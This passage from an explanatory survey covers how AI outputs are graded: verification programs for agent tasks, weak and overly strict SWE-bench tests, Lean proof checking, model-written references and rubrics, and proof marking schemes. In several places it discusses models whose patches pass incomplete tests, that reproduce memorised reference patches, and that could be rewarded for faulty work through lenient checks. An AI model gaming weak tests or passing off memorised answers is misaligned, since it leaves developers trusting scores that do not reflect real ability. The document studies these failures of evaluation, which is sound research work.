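| 14 billion | Model | 65.4 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| 14 billion | Code | 65.0 | 29.5 | 8.4 |
| 14 billion | Both | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

Using code and the model together gave the best score in every comparison except one, where it tied with the model alone. Wang and colleagues write that code alone improves on the model alone, but it does so in only three of the nine comparisons in this table. For the largest agent on τ²-bench, training with either code or the model alone was worse than no training.

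Code alone gave false negatives because it required every success to leave a particular trace. In one case, an agent had to create a routine, but the application malfunctioned and the database looked the same before and after. A program that required a change would have reported a failure. The record of the agent's actions showed that the request had succeeded, and GPT-5 marked the task as completed.

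The model alone could make the opposite mistake. Another agent had to add a session to an existing event, but after an error it created a duplicate event and added the session to that instead. Every action in the record appeared to work, but the program showed that the original event hadn't changed.

GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74 of a sample of 100 simulated applications, so code alone might do better with more reliable software. Using both also depends on a capable model to weigh the evidence. Three models each graded the same 100 records five times, using the program's findings. GPT-5.1 contradicted its own majority verdict at least once on 9% of the records, and Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, on 24%.

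### Test suites as ready-made checks

Programmers routinely write tests, small programs that run software and compare the result with the expected one. A developer with a test suite can grade a model's code by running the tests. The best-known example is SWE-bench, which takes reported problems (issues) from twelve open-source Python projects. A model has to write a patch, a change to the project's code meant to fix the issue. The patch passes if it satisfies the tests that the project's developers added with their own fix, as well as older tests that check whether everything else still works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers approved.

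A test suite can show only that a patch works in the situations it tests. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an issue in seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The developers wanted a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values to handle missing data. Their test removed values from both x and y. One agent's patch deleted the missing values from x and y separately, then stopped with an error if the two lists had different lengths.

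Suppose x is the height and y the weight of five people. If both values are missing for the second person, the patch is left with four heights and four weights, and the curve comes out right. If only the height is missing, the patch has four heights and five weights and stops with an error. If the second person's height and the fourth person's weight are missing, the lists are equally long, but some heights are paired with another person's weight, and the patch would fit a curve to them without any warning. A correct fix has to remove every person for whom either value is missing.

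*UTBoost* had GPT-4o write additional tests and found that the original tests were insufficient for 26 of the 500 tasks. On those tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed were wrong.

Reading test results can also go wrong. SWE-bench uses a small program to extract each test's name and outcome from a log. When a log entry ran over two lines, this program sometimes extracted a comment, such as "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. Correcting the program exposed 79 patches that SWE-bench Verified had wrongly recorded as passing. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a case from early research on automatic repair in which some patches changed the interpreter that runs PHP programs, and the patched interpreter was then used in judging its own tests.

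### Making the tests stronger

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger effort from an overlapping team, strengthened the tests in two stages. In the first, an analysis program identified the lines of code that a fix affects, and GPT-5 wrote tests for those that no existing test had run. But a test can run a line without checking the result, so in the second stage GPT-5 wrote deliberately faulty patches that passed all the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them.

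The researchers ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original suites. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. At least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks.

One of the rejected groups came from a task in Django, a framework for building websites. The developers' fix converts a database password to text before passing it to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed a new test that used a number as the password. These patches do behave differently from the developers' fix, but the issue, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a programmer could argue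 that the patches did what it asked.

Tests can also have the opposite fault and require more than the task does. GPT-5 saw the developers' own fix, the reference patch, when it wrote the new tests. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 where the first version of these tests depended on details of that patch and so could reject a correct alternative. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the 19.78%. If the 53 tasks are left out, 1,683 patches are still rejected, about 15%.

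*SWE-ABS* reports the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues point out that this figure counts tasks with faulty tests. It doesn't show what share of correct patches the tests rejected. The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 of the rejections to wrong logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. They had no category for correct patches, so this is limited evidence that the rejections were fair.

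PatchDiff, an earlier study that Wu and colleagues review, shows more clearly how hard such cases are to decide. It ran each project's full set of developer tests on 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and found that 68 were wrong. It then generated inputs to look for differences between each patch and the reference patch, and flagged 260 patches as suspicious. People inspected 77 of those and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Often nobody had specified what the program should do where the two patches differed.

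Tests also become weaker evidence once the model has used them to improve its patch. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 patches that passed a set of machine-written tests, and 50 of these (22%) failed hidden tests. After the system used the machine-written tests to revise its patches, 251 passed them, but 64 of these (25%) failed the hidden tests. GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 33% to 36%. The increases are small, but they are a reason to keep some tests back for the final grading.

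### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found many tests that were too strict. The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI's model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 59.4%:

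- For 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of implementation that a correct fix didn't need. In one task from pylint, a tool that looks for errors in code, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentioned that name, so a correct patch that used another name failed.
- For 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the developers' fix had resolved three issues. The model saw the description of only one but had to pass the tests for all three.
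- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model often failed them. Unfair tests are one reason a model fails, so the figure is weak evidence about the other 362 tasks. But it amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole set was faulty.

Unfair tests reward a model for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the reference patch or specific details for some tasks.

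OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder set. *SWE-ABS* found weak tests there too. On a sample of 150 tasks, strengthened tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified, so difficult tasks don't necessarily come with thorough tests. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The faults included tests that were too strict and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, incomplete tests were the main problem engineers chose most often, while the AI-assisted review identified them as the main problem for only 4.1%.

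Lenient tests raise a model's score and strict ones lower it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. In training, lenient tests reward faulty programs, while strict ones teach the model to guess what a particular developer would have written.

### Formal proof checkers

A proof checker removes the problem of untested cases. Testing a function on a thousand inputs doesn't guarantee that it works on the next one, but a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. In Lean, the formal language introduced earlier, the author writes a statement and a proof in which every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results. A small core program, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules of logic. The check is mechanical, so a grader can run it without any mathematical insight. Apart from kernel bugs, the main risks are assumptions the author has added and gaps marked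 for later. These are easy to find because Lean can list everything a proof assumes.

Lean's kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose a developer wants proof that a program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output always be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

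The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 is an extreme example of how the work divides. Lean can check its 17 million lines. People have to check the statement at the end, along with the definitions on which it rests. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which assigns a complex number to every complex number s except 1. In a form suitable for Lean, it reads roughly as follows:

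for every complex number s other than 1, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2

People would soon notice some mistakes in a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. If it left out the exception for −2, −4, −6 and so on, where ζ is zero, the statement would be false and nobody could prove it. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. For numbers s with a real part greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which is how textbooks usually introduce it. If someone restricted the formal statement to those numbers, it would be true simply because ζ is never zero there. Lean would accept a short proof, and the result would not show that the Riemann hypothesis was still open.

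Lean's main library already contains a definition of ζ and a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. A proof of that statement is more convincing than a proof of a statement written specially for it, because other mathematicians could inspect the library's wording before anyone had a proof to defend. Comparing a few lines and their definitions with the original problem is far less work than reading 17 million lines, but it still takes someone who understands the hypothesis.

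## Can models write the references and rubrics themselves?

Many of the aids that improved grading came from people who could do the task themselves. For the lease question, graders saw an answer that financial analysts had worked out, and physicians decided what HealthBench's criteria should require. Whoever writes such an aid needs the ability that the grader would otherwise need.

References and rubrics are useful because an able author does the hard work once, and the grader can then judge thousands of outputs. This doesn't work when no able author is available or experts cost too much. A stronger model can write the aids for a weak grader, as GPT-4o did in Shi and colleagues' experiments, but the best model would have to write its own.

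Writing a reference answer or a list of criteria before grading might prevent some of a model's mistakes, even though it adds no new information, because models don't always use all their abilities when they grade. In 2023, GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to problems that it could solve when it saw only the question.

### References that the grader writes itself

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 11 graders on 21 sets of questions. The graders judged outputs from three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and most of the graders were stronger than those models. Each grader also answered every question itself, so the researchers could split its verdicts by whether its own answer was right.

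The table shows results for five graders on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The F1 scores are for unaided grading. The last two columns measure how much a grader's verdicts depended on its own knowledge.

| Grader | F1, own answer right | F1, own answer wrong | Correlation, unaided | Correlation, own reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
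| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Graders get higher F1 scores on questions they can answer, but much of the difference arises because more of the outputs on those questions are right. When a grader misses a question, the weaker models have usually missed it too. The F1 scores therefore overstate how much knowing the answer helps a grader judge. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones, whether or not it knows the answer. If 80 of 100 outputs are right, it accepts 76 right and 12 wrong ones, which gives an F1 of 0.90. If only 20 are right, it accepts 19 right and 48 wrong ones, and its F1 falls to 0.44.

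The real graders were lenient in this way. On MMLU-Pro, they overestimated the share of correct outputs by 11 to 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 recognized only about 60% of wrong outputs as wrong, even when they had answered the question correctly themselves.

To remove the effect of the outputs, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. For each output, G is 1 if the grader answered the question correctly, J is 1 if its verdict was right, and A is 1 if the output was right. Each is otherwise 0. If r(G, J) is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and so on, the partial correlation is:

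(r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)) / √((1 − r(G, A)²) × (1 − r(J, A)²))

A value of 0 means that G and J have no linear relationship after controlling for A. In unaided grading, 25 of the 33 values reported for three main sets of questions were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5, so a grader that could answer a question correctly often failed to use that answer when grading.

The researchers then put the grader's own earlier answer into the prompt as the reference. This raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values were now above 0.5. They see this as an advantage because a developer could choose a grader by how well it answers questions.

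A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better grading, though, because it can rise when the grader makes fewer mistakes on questions it can answer or when it makes more mistakes on the others. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved F1 only for graders that could answer more than about half of the questions, and Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between tests.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each question has one right answer and the grader accepts an output only if it matches the grader's own answer. If the grader knows the answer, every verdict is right. If it doesn't, it rejects every right output, and it rejects wrong outputs unless they contain the same mistake. Its accuracy is therefore:

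a + (1 − a) × d

Here a is the share of questions the grader answers correctly. On the questions it misses, d is the share of outputs that give a different wrong answer from the grader's. If a is 0.6 and d is 0.3, grading accuracy is 72%.

A stronger generator makes this worse because it correctly answers more of the questions the grader gets wrong, which lowers d. If d falls to 0.1, accuracy drops to 64%, although the grader hasn't changed. The method penalises a strong model for being right where the grader is wrong, and a model trained on such verdicts would learn to repeat the grader's mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues' results fit this, since GPT-4o graded worse with its own wrong answers as references than with no references.

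### Revising the output under review

A reference written from scratch may also differ from a good output because the task has many good answers. *REVISEVAL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has a model revise the output being graded and uses the revision as the reference. The grader can then look at what the revision changed. When there are two outputs to compare, *REVISEVAL* picks one at random to revise and shows the reviser the other as a possibly flawed guide.

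One task was to write the ending of a story about a two-year-old eating an apple. In the output, the child drops some apples and struggles to pick them up. In the human reference, the child chokes at a party. Comparing the two reveals little about the output's quality, whereas a revision of the output keeps the dropped apples and improves the writing. On such story endings, the human reference lowered the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's scores from 0.24 to 0.18, while a revision raised it to 0.25.

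The next table shows how often two graders agreed with people's choices between pairs of outputs, averaged over three tests of general instructions. The researchers had trained the Llama grader to imitate GPT-4's evaluations.

| Reference | Llama 3.1 8B as grader (%) | GPT-4 as grader (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 74.9 |
| Llama's own attempt at the task | 65.1 | not tested |
| Llama's revision of an output | 65.9 | not tested |
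| GPT-4's own attempt at the task | 68.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4's revision of an output | 70.4 | 78.1 |

For the Llama grader, which model wrote the reference mattered more than whether it was a fresh attempt or a revision. Replacing Llama's revisions with GPT-4's added 4.5 points. Using revisions instead of fresh attempts added only 0.8 points when Llama wrote them and 1.6 when GPT-4 did. Still, both graders did better with references they had written themselves than with none.

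Revising an output to produce its reference is risky when the reviser misses an error. Suppose an output about Abigail's lease gives an expense of $10,500 instead of the correct $7,875. A reviser that doesn't notice may improve the wording but leave the figure unchanged. The grader then finds $10,500 in both the output and the reference, so the wrong figure appears correct.

A reference written from scratch would contain this figure only if its author made the same mistake. A reviser reads the flawed solution first, which led GPT-4 to accept wrong answers in 2023. The averages in the table combine cases where the reviser found the error with cases where it didn't, so they don't show how large this risk is. On LLMBar, the only one of the three tests with outputs designed to mislead graders, both graders did about one point worse with their own revisions than with their fresh attempts. We would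 expect this, but the difference is too small to prove much.

### Rubrics written by models

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricBench* that models are also poor at writing rubrics, though this looks easier than writing a reference because a rubric only has to say what a good answer needs. They collected 1,147 pairs of outputs from existing tests, covering conversation, programming, science, instruction following and safety. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each task, and a senior reviewer combined them. The annotators saw only the instruction, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the outputs.

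Each grader then chose between the outputs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. The table shows how often it picked the output that people preferred.

| Grader | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
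| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The graders were much better at applying good criteria than at writing them. They did 22 to 28 points better with human rubrics than with their own. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest grader with either kind of rubric, did 13 points better with human rubrics than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own.

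The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose some pairs because they were likely to mislead a grader, for instance because the worse output was at least 1.5 times as long or sounded more confident, and other pairs because models had reasoned badly about them. This selection explains why two of the graders scored well below 50% without a rubric.

One example shows what the models' rubrics left out. A user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required the answer to acknowledge this and define what the code would cover. The model-written rubric required particular programming libraries and was based on the assumption that the code could handle every case. It therefore favoured an output that falsely claimed to be complete over one that explained the limits.

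Another user asked what $120,000 would grow to in 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an output that assumed 3% did better than one that asked. In both cases the model misunderstood the task and wrote a rubric that fit its misunderstanding. A grader that misunderstood the task in the same way would have made the same mistake without a rubric.

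Zhang and colleagues also compared the models' criteria with human ones. Rubrics from five automatic methods covered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched no human one. The low coverage is more serious than the unmatched criteria, which the researchers call hallucinations. That term is too harsh, because a sensible criterion can be missing from a short human list.

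Generating more criteria didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. With human criteria, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two per task to 85.3% with up to eight. Having the model repeatedly refine its own rubric changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most.

The graders still made mistakes with human rubrics. One rubric required complete replacement code. The grader noted that output B failed this requirement but chose B anyway because its explanation was better. Rubric writers therefore also need to make clear which criteria are essential.

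### Asking for criteria from several roles

In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest that models miss criteria because they consider a task from only one point of view. They ask a model for criteria five times, once each as a user, an expert in the subject, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. Each time, the model sees the question and a sample answer, and gives every criterion a weight from 1 to 3. A program combines the lists and removes exact duplicates, and the same model then applies the criteria.

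This can catch the kind of omission *RubricBench* found. For a request to analyse every company on the NASDAQ, an ordinary rubric rewarded listing them all. The combined rubric required the answer to state that this was impractical and to limit its scope. The model evidently had the knowledge to write that criterion but needed a different prompt to use it.

The table compares rubrics from one general prompt, which also included a sample answer, with rubrics from the five roles. The grader usually has to find one right output among four in RewardBench 2, and it chooses between two in JudgeBench.

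| Model | RewardBench 2, one prompt (%) | RewardBench 2, five roles (%) | JudgeBench, one prompt (%) | JudgeBench, five roles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.3 | 51.2 | 40.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.7 | 59.2 | 35.1 | 56.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.9 | 65.3 | 47.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.4 | 73.7 | 67.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.4 | 74.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 |

Part of the gain may come from having more criteria. Outputs often get equal scores under a short rubric, and a tie counts as a mistake in RewardBench 2. Ties may also explain why three models scored below 50% on JudgeBench with one prompt. To test the effect of more criteria alone, Fu and colleagues ran the general prompt five times with Qwen 2.5 3B and combined the results. Accuracy rose to 43.9% on RewardBench 2 and 45.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 51.2% and 55.1% with five roles. So the variety of roles did help,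 at least for this small model.

Fu and colleagues assessed coverage in two indirect ways. They first plotted the criteria on a map that places similar ones close together. Criteria from the five roles covered most of the area that those from the single prompt did, as well as some areas where the single prompt produced few or none. But the map can't show whether the criteria in these new areas are important or irrelevant.

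They also had Qwen 2.5 3B write both kinds of rubric for 400 questions. GPT-4o then wrote answers that met every criterion but were as bad as possible in other ways, and scored their quality from 0 to 10. A rubric with fewer gaps should force these answers to be better. This test is more useful, but it can reveal only gaps that GPT-4o can recognise. Unlike *RubricBench*, neither method compared the criteria with ones written by people.

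One training experiment tested model-written rubrics against human criteria. GPT-4o wrote rubrics for 2,000 questions, and GPT-OSS-120B used them to reward Qwen 2.5 3B during training. On the hard part of HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, Qwen's score rose from 25.6 to 28.7 with single-prompt rubrics and to 32.1 with rubrics from five roles.

The five roles helped mainly with communication, where the model scored 55.1, against 43.0 with single-prompt rubrics. Its medical accuracy score was slightly lower, at 24.3 against 25.8. Asking a model to play an expert may lead it to consider more aspects of an answer, but it doesn't give it an expert's knowledge.

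### When nobody has the answer

For some tasks, even experts can't write a reference answer. They may not know whether a research project is worth doing until someone has done it, and perhaps not even then. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring the proposals for each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence, and limited how often each proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

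The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference on 60% of the proposal pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. To get the human estimate, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher, and checked whether those scores implied the same preference. A stricter comparison, using only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% agreement, but there were only 50 such pairs.

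With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and none of the other 18 models was clearly better than chance. Their scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 59% for Kimi K3, and newer models didn't consistently do better. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51%.

One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model may lose points for not sharing that person's taste. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave the researchers only about ten minutes per proposal and didn't let the models search the web. The labels also record researchers' preferences rather than results, because nobody carried out the projects.

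*TASTE* offers some evidence about rubrics, because Baig and colleagues ran the models with and without the instructions they had given the researchers. The instructions defined the scores, from 1 for a typical language-model idea to 5 for one worthy of a full-time researcher. Graders also had to penalise ideas that added nothing to published work and ignore details that were easy to fix.

| Model | Without the rubric (%) | With the rubric (%) |
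|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 |

The rubric raised the scores of 15 of the 19 models, but the average rose only from about 47% to 52%. Under the rubric, models were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question, but they often did when both proposals answered the same one. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 of them.

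This was a general rubric for all the proposals, so the result doesn't show that rubrics are useless for such tasks. Criteria written by an expert for one research question might help much more, as physicians' criteria do in HealthBench. They might include a competing explanation that any good experiment on the question must rule out.

Such criteria might settle only some of the researchers' own disagreements. According to Baig and colleagues, 21% of these arose because researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, which a rubric could settle by fixing the weights. Another 9% arose because one researcher didn't know about earlier work, which a search might find. But the largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and neither a person nor a model can write a reliable criterion for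 that without knowing the answer.

An experiment can sometimes settle such a question. In *TasteVal* (2026), experts work on research tasks within fixed limits on time and computing power, and the best attempt at each task becomes the standard for comparison. The standard is then the result of carrying out a plan, rather than an opinion about the plan, but this works only for projects small enough to finish within those limits.

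## How far do these aids replace the grader's own ability?

Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B graded single answers better with a human reference than GPT-4o did without one, so an aid can make up for a large difference in ability. But when Mahmoud and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and a stronger grader the same rubrics, GPT-4o-mini credited far more criteria that the outputs didn't meet. Mathematical proofs are a good place to look for why aids don't always make up the difference, because researchers have given the same aids to proof graders of very different strength.

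### Three tests

Suppose researchers measure a weak and a strong grader, each with and without an aid. They can then ask:

1. Does the weak grader gain more than the strong one?
2. Does the gap between them close, so that both grade equally well with the aid?
3. Does the weak grader with the aid beat the strong grader without it?

The first test is the easiest to pass, because a strong grader has fewer errors left to correct. If a weak grader passes the second, the choice of grader no longer matters once graders have an aid. The third is the most useful for someone who can afford references or a larger grader, but not both.

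On Yan and colleagues' short-answer problems, for example, Qwen3-4B passes the first and third tests against the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. It nearly passes the second, because references narrowed the gap between the two models from 6 percentage points to 2.

### Grading proofs from 0 to 7

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, ran the most detailed comparison for proofs. They had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each write proofs for 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three experts scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Where two experts scored the same proof, their scores were within one point 87.5% of the time. Even the best model scored 6 or higher on fewer than 30% of the problems.

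Each problem came with a reference solution and a marking scheme, a rubric that gives points for steps of the proof and deducts them for errors. One problem is to prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root. Its scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps. A proof with a flaw in the last step can get at most 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality.

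Six models then graded the proofs under four conditions. The table shows how far, on average, their scores were from the experts', so lower is better.

| Grader | No aid | Reference | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
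| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The two weakest graders, R1 and GPT-4o, pass the first test. A marking scheme reduced R1's error by 1.54 points and GPT-4o's by 1.17, compared with 0.61 for o3. Neither passes the second test, although R1 comes close. R1's error was 1.16 points higher than o3's without aids and 0.23 higher when both had the scheme. GPT-4o's error was still 0.76 points higher than o3's when both had the scheme. Only R1 passes the third test. Its error with the scheme (1.30) was clearly lower than o3's without aids (1.68), while GPT-4o's error with the scheme (1.83) was not.

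Without aids, the two weakest graders, R1 and GPT-4o, gave scores that were close to useless. Their average errors were larger than that of a grader that gave every proof 0, which would have equalled the experts' average score of about 2.4. Llama 3.1 70B, which Ma and colleagues tested separately, did worse than that even with a scheme, which reduced its error only from 3.95 to 3.19. Qwen3-235B improved more, from 2.63 to 1.35. Of these eight graders, only GPT-4o and Llama had not been trained to reason at length before answering, and only they remained behind unaided o3 when given aids.

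A smaller experiment with proofs by two much weaker models showed the same result more clearly. These proofs should have been easy to grade, since about 70% deserved a 0. R1 with both aids had an error of 0.75, unaided o3 had 1.76, and GPT-4o with both aids had 2.46.

GPT-4o looks better if only the order of the proofs matters. With both aids, its ranking of the three proofs for each problem agreed with the experts' about as well as unaided o3's did (rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.44). But it gave proofs 1.8 points too many on average. It might therefore help someone pick the best of several proofs, but it can't show whether that proof is any good.

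The aids helped o3 mainly by lowering its scores for bad proofs. Without them, it overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It gave one proof from the Putnam competition a 7, with the comment "essentially correct". With the aids, it identified an inequality in the proof that fails for some numbers, and gave the proof a 1. Good proofs got slightly higher scores with the aids.

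Ma and colleagues built their final grader, ProofGrader, by giving o3 both aids and taking the median of five runs, which reduced the error to 0.93. They then had it choose the best of 16 new proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025. Its choices averaged 4.14 points, close to the 4.62 it would have averaged by always choosing the best proof. When o3 labeled each proof only as correct or incorrect, its choices averaged 2.48.

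### Why more help made some graders worse

Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme reduced o3's error but increased the error of the other five graders. The increase was tiny for GPT-5 and R1 and largest for GPT-4o. The next table shows by how many points each grader overscored on average, which may explain why.

| Grader | No aid | Reference | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
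| o3 | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| o4-mini | 1.57 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 1.82 |

Adding the reference to the scheme made every grader more generous. With the scheme alone, o3 was too harsh, so this brought its grades almost exactly to the experts' level. Most of the other graders were already too generous, so it moved them further from the experts.

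In every row, the result with both aids lies between the results with each aid alone. This may be because the two aids encourage different ways of grading. A scheme directs the grader to specific steps, while a full solution also lets it judge by overall resemblance, which is more forgiving and makes it easier to read a missing step into the proof. This is only a guess, but that error would resemble the one Mahmoud and colleagues saw in rubric graders, which supplied content that the output had only implied.

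The wording of the instructions had a similar effect. Under the standard prompt, graders could award points for equivalent steps when a solution took a different but valid approach. Under a strict version, they had to follow the scheme literally and penalise any deviation. The strict version reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's error from 1.34 to 1.23 and o4-mini's from 1.37 to 1.27, but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.10. Ma and colleagues conclude that a strong grader can apply a scheme flexibly, while a mid-tier grader needs firmer guidance.

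The strict prompt lowered all three graders' scores by about 0.3 to 0.4 points. A simpler explanation is that this helps a grader that is too generous and harms one that isn't. The prompt also made all three slightly worse at ranking the proofs for each problem, so it seems to have corrected the general level of the scores without improving the graders' judgement of individual proofs.

### Proofs that take another route

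A problem can have several valid proofs, and a scheme written from one of them may not fit the others. Ma and colleagues therefore told the experts to use the scheme as a guide to the expected solution and to credit valid alternatives. They also told Gemini to write a separate list of points for each known approach. The grader had to score a proof on the list that fit it best, without adding points from different lists. In the polynomial problem, for example, either of two standard arguments earns full marks for the last step.

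This works for approaches that the author of the scheme knows about. Experts who reviewed early versions complained that partial credit usually followed the official solution. For one competition problem, the human-written scheme gave partial credit based on how strong a bound the student proved, by any method. The machine-written scheme gave it for completing particular steps of the official proof, so a student who proved a useful bound another way could get nothing.

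Graders can also mishandle a proof that changes approach partway through. R1 began its answer to one problem with incorrect equations, then started over and found a valid solution. The experts scored the final argument, but ProofGrader deducted points for the abandoned attempt.

The experts worked from the same schemes as the graders, which probably makes the aids look better than they are. A scheme contains some arbitrary choices, such as whether a step is worth 1 point or 2, and a grader that knows these choices will agree with the experts more often without understanding the proof any better. To test this, Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution with a different scheme. Its error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with a new scheme from Gemini, and to 1.20 with one o3 wrote itself.

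o3's error with the reference alone was 1.33, so about half of the further improvement from adding the scheme depended on the scheme being the experts' own. Even so, if R1 lost as much accuracy with a different scheme as o3 did, its error would be about 1.5, still lower than unaided o3's 1.68. The experts could also see a machine-written assessment of each proof while grading, which may have brought their scores a little closer to the models'.

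### Proofs with planted errors

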